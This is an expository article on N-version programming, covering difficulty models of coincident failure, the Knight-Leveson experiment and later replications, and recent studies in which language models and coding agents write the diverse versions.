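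Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is, on average, no worse than using a single version if θ is at most 0.5 on every input. Voting can then help a great deal even if the versions don't fail independently. In one of their hypothetical populations, no input causes more than 10% of the versions to fail, and the average failure rate is 0.0002. Voting among five versions reduces failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion requests takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough with independent failures.

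### Forcing the versions to differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the calculation to versions built by different methods, for example in different programming languages or with different kinds of testing. A project that prescribes such differences, instead of hoping that they arise by themselves, uses forced diversity. Methods A and B each have their own difficulty function. On a fixed input, one version from each method fails with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and the average over all requests is

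P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average for one method also tend to be harder than average for the other. If those inputs tend to be easier than average for the other method, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method B also has a difficulty of 0.5 on 1% of requests and 0.001 elsewhere, but none of its hard requests are hard for method A. This could happen if B's programmers have a library that finds the smallest circle but mishandle points that lie exactly on a line. A version from A and a version from B then both fail on about 1.1 of 100,000 requests, compared with 3.6 if they failed independently and 250 for two versions from A.

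But a small overlap removes this advantage. If a tenth of A's hard requests are also hard for B, joint failures rise to 26, about seven times the figure for independence. Joint failures fall below the figure for independence only if the methods share less than 1% of their hard requests, which means the overlap must be smaller than chance would produce if each method's hard requests were a random 1% of all requests.

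Forced diversity can still be useful when the covariance is positive. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, a mixed pair cannot fail together more often than the average of a pair from A and a pair from B. If the two methods produce equally good pairs, mixing them therefore never increases joint failures and usually reduces them. If one method produces better pairs, replacing the second A version with one from B helps only if B does better on the inputs where A tends to fail. In the example, B has to fail on less than about half of A's hard requests for the replacement to help. B's failures on other requests hardly affect the joint rate, but they cause more disagreements.

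With majority voting, however, versions from different methods can do worse than versions from a single method, even when all the methods are equally reliable. Suppose there are three groups of requests, each making up 1% of the total. Method A always fails on the first and second groups, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. A vote among three versions from A fails on 2% of requests. A vote among one version from each method fails on 3%, because two of the three versions are wrong in every group. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) confirm that this can happen in *Modelling software design diversity*.

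A negative covariance is hard to arrange because designers rarely know which inputs a method handles badly. They may know which mistakes a programming language encourages, but not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the data in Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately inserted faults. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, and they saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

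*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compares old human-written programs with programs written by language models. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs for the number-sequence problem, about 43% of the human-written programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs by commercial models. In some groups of programs for this problem, a human-written program and one by a language model failed together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But Almeida and colleagues warn against choosing a weak program to pair with another just because it is different. Some pairs that included a program by a smaller model scored extremely well on their measure, although nearly all of the reliability came from the human-written program.

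### Averages and actual pairs

The formulas give the average over all pairs that could be drawn, and an actual pair can be far from that average. In the example, a quarter of all pairs have the circle fault in both versions and fail together on all 1,000 hard requests. The other three quarters hardly ever fail together. If each version instead failed on its own random half of the hard requests, the difficulty function θ would be the same, but nearly every pair would fail together on about 250 of them. Because θ alone doesn't distinguish between these cases, a designer who has chosen two tools has to test those two.

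The difficulty of a new request is also unknown, and estimating it takes many versions and a known right answer, as in the experiment by Almeida and colleagues. A designer can instead test the versions separately on different classes of requests. Littlewood and colleagues suggest multiplying the two versions' failure rates within each class and adding up the products, weighted by how common each class is. Suppose a tester puts the flattest triangles, 5% of all requests, in their own class, and this class contains all the hard requests. Each version fails on about 10% of the class on average, so the calculation gives a joint failure rate of 0.0005. That is 14 times p² but only a fifth of the true rate, because difficulty also varies within the class. The result is therefore best treated as a lower limit on the joint failure rate that anyone should claim without direct evidence.

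Eckhardt and Lee counted all coincident failures, whether or not the wrong results matched. They were considering critical systems such as flight control, where losing a function can be dangerous even if the system detects the loss. If an agent can stop safely when versions disagree, the remaining danger is identical wrong answers, which a comparison can't detect. The same derivation gives the probability of identical wrong answers. If a share θₖ(x) of the versions returns a particular wrong answer k, two versions give the same wrong answer with a probability equal to the sum of θₖ(x)² over all wrong answers k.

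If the circle tool returned a radius, and the half of the versions that fail on hard inputs were spread evenly over five wrong values, this sum would be 5 × 0.1², or 0.05, instead of 0.25. A comparison would then miss about 50 of the 250 joint failures per 100,000 requests, whereas it misses all 250 when the only answers are "true" and "false". Wrong answers aren't always spread this evenly when a question has more possible answers, because one wrong answer may be especially likely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

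### Testing both versions on the same cases

Debugging makes each version more reliable but can also make the versions more alike. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, modelled this for testers who notice every failure and always repair the fault behind it. If each version gets its own randomly chosen set of tests, the two versions still fail independently on any fixed input. If both get the same set, they don't, because a fault that the tests miss in one version is likely to survive in the other. The probability that both fail on an input x is then

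(average failure rate on x after testing)² + variance of that rate between test sets.

Suppose half of all test sets include a triangle that exposes the circle fault. The table covers only the 1,000 hard requests among 100,000.

| Testing | Failures of each version | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 250 |
| A different test set for each version | 250 | 62.5 |
| The same test set for both | 250 | 125 |
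| Two test sets, both run on both versions | 125 | 62.5 |

Testing both versions on one shared test set leads to twice as many joint failures as testing each on its own set, though each version is equally reliable either way. But running both sets on both versions gives as few joint failures as keeping the sets separate, and makes each version more reliable. Popov and Littlewood conclude that sharing tests can make sense if they are expensive to write and cheap to run. If running them is the main expense, each version should get its own set.

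Without a reference program, testers often use back-to-back testing, in which they compare the versions with each other and investigate every difference. This cannot reveal identical wrong answers. In the worst case, when all coincident failures are identical, it removes only failures that comparing the versions in use would have caught anyway, so each version improves but the joint failure rate stays the same. Two versions with the circle fault can pass any number of such tests on flat triangles, so a long period without disagreements can mean that both are right or that they share their remaining faults.

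Sending every team the same clarification of the specification works much like a shared test, because all versions improve on the same inputs. If the clarification is wrong, they all fail on the same inputs. The same can happen when an agent's designer corrects two models' prompts after looking at the same failed requests.

The calculation also applies to combinations of checks. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) replace the difficulty of an input with the difficulty of finding a fault. If two methods each miss 40% of faults, together they miss 16% plus the covariance. Applying the same method twice gives diminishing returns, because the faults missed the first time tend to be hard to find with that method. They consider the benefits of forced diversity more plausible for fault-finding methods than for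 versions. A designer can often tell that a range check and a relation between runs target different mistakes, but predicting where two complete programs will fail is much harder.

### Language models as the population

When language models act as the versions, θ(x) can stand for the probability that a model drawn at random from all available models answers x wrongly. But a single model's answers vary too, so each model has its own difficulty function. Suppose half of all models always fail on the hard requests and the other half never do. Two different models, drawn at random, then both fail on about 250 of 100,000 requests, but two calls to one randomly drawn model both fail on about 500. A second call to the same model adds almost nothing on hard requests, even though the software makes the two calls separately.

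*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides evidence for this distinction from questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Once the average error on each question is removed, repeated answers from one model are almost uncorrelated, as the second step of the derivation assumes. But over all questions, the errors of two answers have a correlation of 0.91 if the answers come from the same model and 0.59 if they come from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, averaging 30 estimates reduces the variance of the error about as much as averaging 1.65 independent estimates.

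The second difficulty is that models are not independent draws, since developers may train them on the same texts or build one on top of another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two related Llama models that chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choice. When one model derives from another, multiplying their failure probabilities is invalid even for a fixed input, and the joint failure rate can exceed E[θ²].

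It is less clear that buying from two companies counts as using two methods in Littlewood and Miller's sense. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examined models that judge other models' output, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The study of numerical estimates also found no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families. Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models have different difficulty functions.

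Designers also usually pick the most accurate models they can afford rather than drawing them at random, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models agree more on their mistakes. Each release changes the population of models, so a difficulty estimated last year may no longer apply.

Test difficulty also affects how to interpret measurements of joint failure. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compare the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If each program fails 10 of 100 tests, the expected number of shared failures is one. This baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so even programs written with no common influence would tend to share more failures than expected. Nogueira and colleagues therefore analyse ordinary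 tests and edge cases separately, which removes some of the variation in difficulty. Any remaining excess still matters to someone who relies on a cross-check, but it could come from hard tests as well as from the models' shared training.

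## Experiments with human-written versions

Under the difficulty model, separately written programs fail together more often than they would by chance if some inputs are harder than others, but the model does not give the size of the effect. Early experiments could not measure it. In some, the researchers counted an answer as right whenever two versions agreed on it, so they would have missed every identical wrong answer. Knight and Leveson therefore designed their 1986 experiment to test statistically whether the programs failed independently, and used a reference program to decide which outputs were right.

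### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the launch interceptor program in Pascal. They could use any method and any textbook but were not to discuss the project with each other. Each student received 15 inputs with the right answers for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an entry test of 200 random cases, which were different for each program because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

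Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the reference program's. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million such events correspond to about 20 years of operation.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 in all were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on just under 1%. Yet 1,255 inputs made more than one program fail.

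| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

These inputs account for 3,756 of the 18,962 failures, or about one in five. Contact between classmates does not explain these failures, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Program 3 from Virginia failed 2,297 times and program 20 from Irvine 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent. Program 7 failed only 71 times, and each time programs 12 and 14 failed as well. A majority vote among these three would therefore have been wrong at least as often as program 7 alone.

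### The test of independence

Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' measured failure rates. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The probability that more than one fails is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. It comes to about 0.000126, or 126 inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. To compare this with the observed number K in n tests, Knight and Leveson calculated

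z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

which is the distance between the observed and the expected number in standard deviations. Any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. With K = 1,255 and n = 1,000,000, they obtained 100.51.

The calculation assumes that a given program is equally likely to fail on every input. Its rejection therefore doesn't mean that the students influenced each other, because inputs of unequal difficulty would also lead to rejection. In a questionnaire, the students named much the same parts of the task as the hardest, which supports that explanation.

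The table above can also be used to estimate how much the correlation reduces the benefit of using several programs. Two programs chosen at random fail together on an average of 13 inputs in a million, about 36 times as many as if their failures were independent. A single program fails on about 700, so comparing two still reveals all but one failure in 54. The majority of three random programs is wrong on about 37 inputs, 19 times fewer than one program. If failures were independent, it would be wrong on more than 600 times fewer.

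### Cosines and straight lines

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and in their preliminary analysis about half of them involved two or more programs. They describe two shared faults in detail.

Some launch conditions require the program to compare angles, and four students compared the cosines instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes with the angle. Angles of 0.1 and 0.5 degrees have cosines of 0.999998 and 0.99996, which are equal to four decimal places, so a program that compares at that precision treats the angles as equal. All four versions shared this fault, and it caused between 71 and 206 failures in each, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

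Another condition depends on whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this from the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student tested for only one of these values. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The counts differed because the rest of the code differed.

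Knight and Leveson attribute both faults to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and of geometry, not to the specification. Faults that occurred in only one program tended to be ordinary slips, such as writing y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures in one version. One of their hypotheses is that compilers and tests catch most such slips but not the faults caused by misunderstanding.

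### What they did not claim

Knight and Leveson restricted their conclusion to this application and said it might or might not extend to others. They did not claim that N-version programming fails to improve reliability. They thought a system could still reach its reliability target with more versions, as long as its designers allowed for coincident failures in their calculations. But they advised engineers to defer using N-version programming in crucial systems until there was more evidence.

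### The dispute

Algirdas Avižienis, who had proposed the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of it. About five years after the first report, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics regarded N-version programming as a disciplined process, not just several people writing the same program. Knight and Leveson's programmers were students who worked alone on a course project, from a six-page specification and without a required method. Their programs had to pass 200 random tests, which is far too few for life-critical software. In a project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with Honeywell, six paid teams of two worked full time for 12 weeks under written rules on isolation and communication. Only one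 pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical, and the 11 faults found later included one more identical pair. Avižienis conjectured that such a process would have eliminated most of the faults in Knight and Leveson's 1986 programs before acceptance.

Later results partly support the critics. Bishop reports that a flight control project with Rockwell used an improved form of the UCLA process and produced only two similar faults, each in at most two of 12 versions. Knight and Leveson's programs had eight similar faults, one of which appeared in four versions. After two rounds of testing, the Rockwell programs contained about 0.05 faults per thousand lines, compared with about 3 in the 1986 experiment.

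The use of students limits how far the 1986 results extend, but it doesn't explain them. UCLA's programmers were students too. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that participant's program failed on the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student with none. The charge that the 1986 programs were of poor quality is also weak. They failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in an earlier experiment by Kelly failed on 27%. Kelly's test cases may have been unusually hard, though. Knight and Leveson found no published failure rates for the Honeywell project.

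Their best argument is that the critics counted faults, whereas independence is a property of failures. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low number of identical faults is weak evidence of how often the programs fail together. The Honeywell specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. If testers then look for faults by comparing the versions, they cannot find faults that all the versions share.

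Joseph objected that a voting system delivers a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a missing answer is a failure too, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. The distinction made no difference in this experiment. Knight and Leveson got the same results when they recounted the votes separately for each of the 241 values, because two programs that are wrong about the same true-or-false value always agree. For the same reason, the task could not show how often wrong answers match when an answer can take many values.

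Avižienis also objected to the word "experiment" because it implied that others could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had published their method and specification. Shape of Code reports that Ron and colleagues later used that specification to repeat the experiment with language models.

The reply is less convincing about what the 1986 paper advised. It quotes the advice to defer N-version programming as applying only where engineers had assumed independence in their reliability analysis, but the copy in MIT's archive does not contain that condition. Readers of that copy had some reason to read the advice as a warning against the method itself.

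The critics were wrong to suggest that a better process had restored independence, because they had not tested for it. A better process probably does reduce the number of shared faults, as they argued, but the Rockwell project's low count can't be credited to the process alone, because the project also tested its programs more heavily and had a different task.

### Different mistakes on the same inputs

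*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures of the 27 programs to their causes. In some cases, students had made equivalent mistakes. In others, the mistakes looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs, but the programs still failed together. Brilliant and colleagues explain this by special cases in the input that cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. Three points that lie almost on a line are a plausible example, because they can expose two unrelated faults, the wrong formula for the circle and the comparison of cosines.

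Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in how the students worked would not have greatly affected such faults. This also limits what a designer can learn from reading the code of two tools, since two programs with no mistakes in common may still fail on the same inputs.

Bishop offers another explanation, error masking, in which "or" rules hide wrong intermediate values. A launch condition holds if any suitable group of points meets it, and 100 points contain 98 groups of three consecutive points. If a program overlooks one qualifying group, the mistake shows only when no other group qualifies.

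Suppose two programs each overlook a group on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, and the mistake is visible only on the 5% of inputs where no other group qualifies. In 10 million inputs, each program makes the mistake 100,000 times, and 5,000 of those are visible. Both programs make it on the same input 1,000 times, and 50 of those are visible. If the visible failures were independent, we would expect only 5,000 × 5,000 / 10,000,000, or 2.5, joint failures. The programs visibly fail together 20 times as often as that, even though their internal errors are independent. In general, the factor is one divided by the share of inputs on which the mistake can be visible.

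Bishop estimates that masking could raise joint failures in the launch interceptor task by a factor of ten to a hundred, which makes the task close to a worst case. The factor of 36 calculated above lies in that range, so masking may account for much of the correlation. That possibility is a better reason for caution about the 1986 figures than the use of students. Much less masking can occur in tasks that consist mainly of arithmetic.

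Individual faults can also make programs fail together less often than they would by chance. In a follow-up to a reactor protection experiment, researchers switched single faults on and off and measured how often each pair failed on the same input. Some pairs never did, because one fault only produced a 1 when the correct answer was 0, and the other only produced a 0 when the correct answer was 1.

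### NASA's twenty programs

In 1985, NASA sponsored an experiment on an arithmetic task, and Eckhardt and others published the results in 1991. Twenty teams of two graduate students from four universities wrote programs to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which could be broken. According to Knight and Leveson, the teams used a process closely related to UCLA's, and Kelly was among the researchers. The programs went through two sets of tests, with 75 and 1,196 cases, and then ran on more than 900,000 inputs. The researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, and as many as eight versions failed on the same input.

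Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, give the average results for each state of the sensors.

| Sensors broken beforehand | Another sensor fails | One version: failures per million | Majority of three: failures per million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
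| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

Voting helped in every state, but by very different amounts, so the overall gain depends on how often each state occurs. Bishop gives a factor of only 4, while the averages in Knight and Leveson's reply imply about 30.

Individual groups of versions also differed widely from the average. Depending on the state, 60% to 80% of all possible groups of three outvoted every failure. But for about one group in ten, voting reduced failures by 20% or less.

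Most of the joint failures came from nearly identical faults, which arose when teams misunderstood the specification or the problem. Two quite different faults also caused many joint failures. Both were in the module that detects broken sensors and tended to show when a sensor's status changed.

### The same task in Hong Kong

In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong each wrote a C program for the same task from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs after an entry test of about 1,200 cases. Thirty versions never failed, and the other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and no input made three versions fail.

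Version 34 passed the entry test but was involved in all 57 joint failures in the experiment. Its programmers had tuned it to pass its tests by writing an intermediate result for one test case directly into the code instead of computing it.

The total of 57 looks like independence, which would predict about 63. The individual pairs tell a different story.

| Pair of versions | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
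|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |

Version 29 failed only in exceptional sensor states and version 22 mostly in ordinary ones, so they had little opportunity to fail together. Versions 22 and 34, by contrast, had related faults. The two deviations nearly cancel out in the total.

Cai and colleagues report that three versions were about 15,000 times as reliable as one, but they miscalculated. They divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, as if each joint failure affected only one group. A pair that fails together outvotes the third version in all 32 groups that contain it. A group of three therefore fails on average 57 × 32 / 5,984, or 0.30, times per 100,000 inputs, compared with 139 for one version. That makes three versions about 460 times as reliable as one, which is still a far larger gain than in the earlier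 experiments.

Their gain of 80 to 330 for NASA's programs is also too high. It is based on an average failure rate of 6.9%, but the almost 100,000 failures they mention, over 20 versions and 920,746 tests, give a rate of only about 0.5%. This is close to the 0.6% that Knight and Leveson give. With a rate of 0.6%, the gain falls to between 7 and 29.

The faults are more informative than these ratios. Students working 17 years later, in another country and another programming language, repeated some of the NASA teams' mistakes. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits. In both projects, the part that displayed the results had the most shared faults, although it was the easiest. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers took it too lightly. The tests before acceptance caught these faults, but the repetition shows that mistakes can come from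 the task rather than from a particular group of programmers.

### Voting on untested programs

Avižienis had suggested that versions could skip part of the usual testing, because voting would make up for the missing tests and the savings would help pay for the extra versions. Shimeall examined this idea in his thesis, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*. He applied voting, checks inside the programs, testing, code reading and automatic analysis of how data flows through the code to separately written versions. He concluded that voting is no substitute for testing, and that voting on untested programs may improve them too little for systems where reliability matters. Most faults were found by only one of the five techniques, so dropping any of them would have left faults that the others missed.

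But testing does not remove all faults equally well. Knight and Leveson report that in Shimeall's work with Leveson, even extensive tests were unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suspect that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. In a reactor protection experiment that Bishop describes, tests removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the faults that came from the specification. The specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults overall and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance.

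This makes it risky to multiply the benefit of testing by the benefit of voting, because joint failures may hardly change as the versions improve.

### Pairs from a programming contest

None of these experiments had more than 34 versions, so one bad program could change the result. Van der Meulen avoided this by using the archive of the University of Valladolid's Online Judge, which by May 2004 held more than 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 programming problems. For each problem he studied, he ran the programs on thousands of inputs and calculated how often two randomly chosen ones failed together. He then removed the worst programs step by step, as in his work on checks.

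Pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently. For reliable programs, using two instead of one reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average, the same order of magnitude as the factor of 54 for Knight and Leveson's pairs. How close this is to independence depends on how often each program fails. If each fails on one input in 100, independent failures would also give a factor of 100. If each fails on one in 10,000, independence would give a factor of 10,000, so a factor of 100 means that joint failures are a hundred times as frequent as predicted.

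The archive also shows that some mistakes are much more common than others. For the number-sequence problem, 8,069 authors submitted a wrong program on their first attempt. Van der Meulen grouped the programs that failed on exactly the same inputs and got 1,012 groups. Only a few of these failure patterns were common, and a few faults determined most of the difficulty function. Two wrong programs were therefore likely to share one of the common faults.

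Pairing programs in different languages brought only a small extra gain, even though Pascal programmers made hardly any mistakes in simple counting loops, where C and C++ programmers made many. The three languages are fairly similar, so this does not rule out a larger effect from methods that differ more.

Van der Meulen had far more programs than the university experiments did, but little control. He knew almost nothing about the programmers, and the programs were short. The programmers also received only a verdict such as "wrong answer" after each attempt, which is an unusual way to debug. The factor of 100 is a good indication of what two small programs can achieve, but a weak basis for predicting the gain from two large systems.

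### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Correlated failures reduce the value of extra versions without making them worthless. In 1997, Les Hatton argued in *IEEE Software* that three versions of ordinary quality should be compared with the single version a developer could build with the same effort. Littlewood and colleagues explain that, in his argument, voting is better if it reduces failures by a larger factor than spending the extra effort on a single version would. Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as the required reliability increased.

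Knight and Leveson's data support the first part. A majority vote of three programs fails 19 times less often than the average single program. Eight of the 27 programs were good enough to match that, with at most four failures in a million, but a developer who commissions one program does not know whether it will be that good.

The factor of 19 somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused half of all failures. The median program failed only 97 times, so a program about 2.6 times more reliable would match the average vote. Littlewood and colleagues recalculated the gain after removing the best or the worst programs, as if the developers had worked less or more carefully.

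| Programs included | One version: failures per million | Majority of three: failures per million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the 6 best | 902 | 60 | 15 |
| All 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| Without the worst | 354 | 32 | 11 |
| Without the 4 worst | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| Without the 9 worst | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| Without the 15 worst | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

The gain falls at first and then rises, which broadly agrees with Hatton's expectation. But the last row is based on only four inputs on which two of the remaining 12 programs failed together, so a few more such inputs would have changed it substantially. In the NASA data, the trend is the opposite. The gain was 2 to 5 in the four sensor states where single versions were most reliable, and 12 and 64 in the other two.

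Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. The NASA figures also compare the same programs in different conditions, not careful developers with careless ones. But the data are enough to refute the claim that the gain always grows with reliability. In their own preliminary models, the gain could rise or fall as reliability increased.

Hatton's argument also depends on what the same effort would achieve if spent on one version. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, reports that Lui Sha examined this trade-off in 2001 for a fixed budget and almost always preferred one reliable version to three with a vote. The Rockwell project allows a rough comparison within a single set of programs. After the first round of testing, a vote among three versions reduced failures by a factor of about 13. The second round reduced faults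 per thousand lines by a factor of ten and left 11 of the 12 versions without known faults. Faults and failures are different measures, but in that project more testing of one version would have been a serious alternative to writing two more.

The costs are different for the designer of an agent, who can put more effort into improving a tool that their own team maintains but not a service that another company runs. For such a service, the alternative to adding a second source is usually to pay for a better one. If the better service costs as much as three ordinary ones and fails one-fifth as often, a vote among the three is more reliable if its gain is 19, but not if its gain is 4.

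## Experiments with language models and coding agents

Extra versions of a program were expensive when each needed its own team. A coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct programs, can produce another version very cheaply. This removes the main practical objection to N-version programming, but the method still depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

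### Forty-eight versions by coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues published a repeat of the 1986 experiment. They tested 23 models across five harnesses (the software around the model): Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The models ranged from small ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to write the launch interceptor program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which makes 69 combinations of model and language. The agents received the original specification, 15 solved examples and the function for comparing numbers, but no hints about the method.

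Forty-eight programs passed the entry test of 200 random cases. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no program, five produced programs that crashed and four produced programs that gave wrong results. Shape of Code notes that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

The admitted programs were more reliable than the students'. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the 48 averaged 387 failures each, compared with 698 for the students' programs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, which is 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. This ratio is smaller than the factor of ten in 1986, but the count includes each input only once, whether two programs failed on it or twenty.

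The published figures on pairs and votes imply a much stronger correlation. Eighteen agent programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of them fail on no others. The remaining ten joint failures come from a single pair. In the 1986 experiment, no input made more than eight of the 27 student programs fail. Two agent programs chosen at random fail together on about 57 inputs in a million, more than 500 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Comparing two agent programs misses about one failure in seven, while comparing two student programs missed one in 54.

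The shared fault is the circle mistake, which affects two of the 15 launch conditions. The Rust programs, which have the same number of failing inputs, fail on no other conditions. Programs in all three languages and from several vendors' agents contained the mistake. None of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed.

Changing the programming language did not reduce joint failures. The 13 Pascal programs, the 17 Rust programs and the 18 Python programs each had 419 joint failures within their own group, compared with the 3 to 24 expected if programs failed independently. Shape of Code's recalculation gives somewhat different numbers but leads to the same conclusion. Ron and colleagues attribute the smaller excess in the whole population to its greater variety. A simpler explanation is that adding programs raises the expected number of joint failures, while the observed number barely changes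 because the same fault recurs in every language.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits the angle conditions better than the circle condition. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle on the other side of the corner, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results in borderline cases because the prescribed comparison function has a relative tolerance. The circle condition is awkwardly worded, but it has only one correct reading, and the faulty programs don't implement it.

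### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 to 130.99, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the individual programs. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

The average gain from voting depends heavily on one program, which failed 10,469 times and caused over half of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, a single program averages 173 failures and a vote averages 123, a reduction by a factor of only 1.4. That program failed on about 1% of inputs, so it had roughly a one in eight chance of passing the entry test. A test with 1,000 cases would almost certainly have rejected it.

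Separating the shared inputs from the others shows what the vote did.

| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the isolated faults but left most of the shared one, the circle mistake. A group fails on all 419 inputs if at least two of its members contain this mistake, so groups that fail at all fail on about 416 inputs on average, much like a single program with the mistake. The mistake appears in 37.5% of the programs and has a majority in 31% of the groups. With groups of five, it would still have a majority in 27%.

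Voting protects against an unlucky choice of program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. That protection is useful to a designer who would otherwise rely on one program and can't test it thoroughly. But one well-chosen test with a flat triangle would have exposed the shared fault in all 18 programs, whereas 200 random cases had an 8% chance of exposing it in any given program.

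Each combination of harness, model and language produced only one program, so the results can't separate a model's tendencies from chance. The experiment also covers only one task, in which one misunderstanding happened to dominate.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira and colleagues (July 2026) tested less powerful models on far more tasks. They selected 224 programming contest problems that were neither trivial nor hopeless for language models. Each of twelve models wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompting strategies, for a total of about 200,000 programs. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Gemma 3, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

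The 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests were discarded. The rest ran on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A program or a vote counted as reliable only if it passed every test.

To judge voting, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness as the share of the possible gain that a vote achieves:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its versions) / (reliability of the vote under independence − average reliability of its versions).

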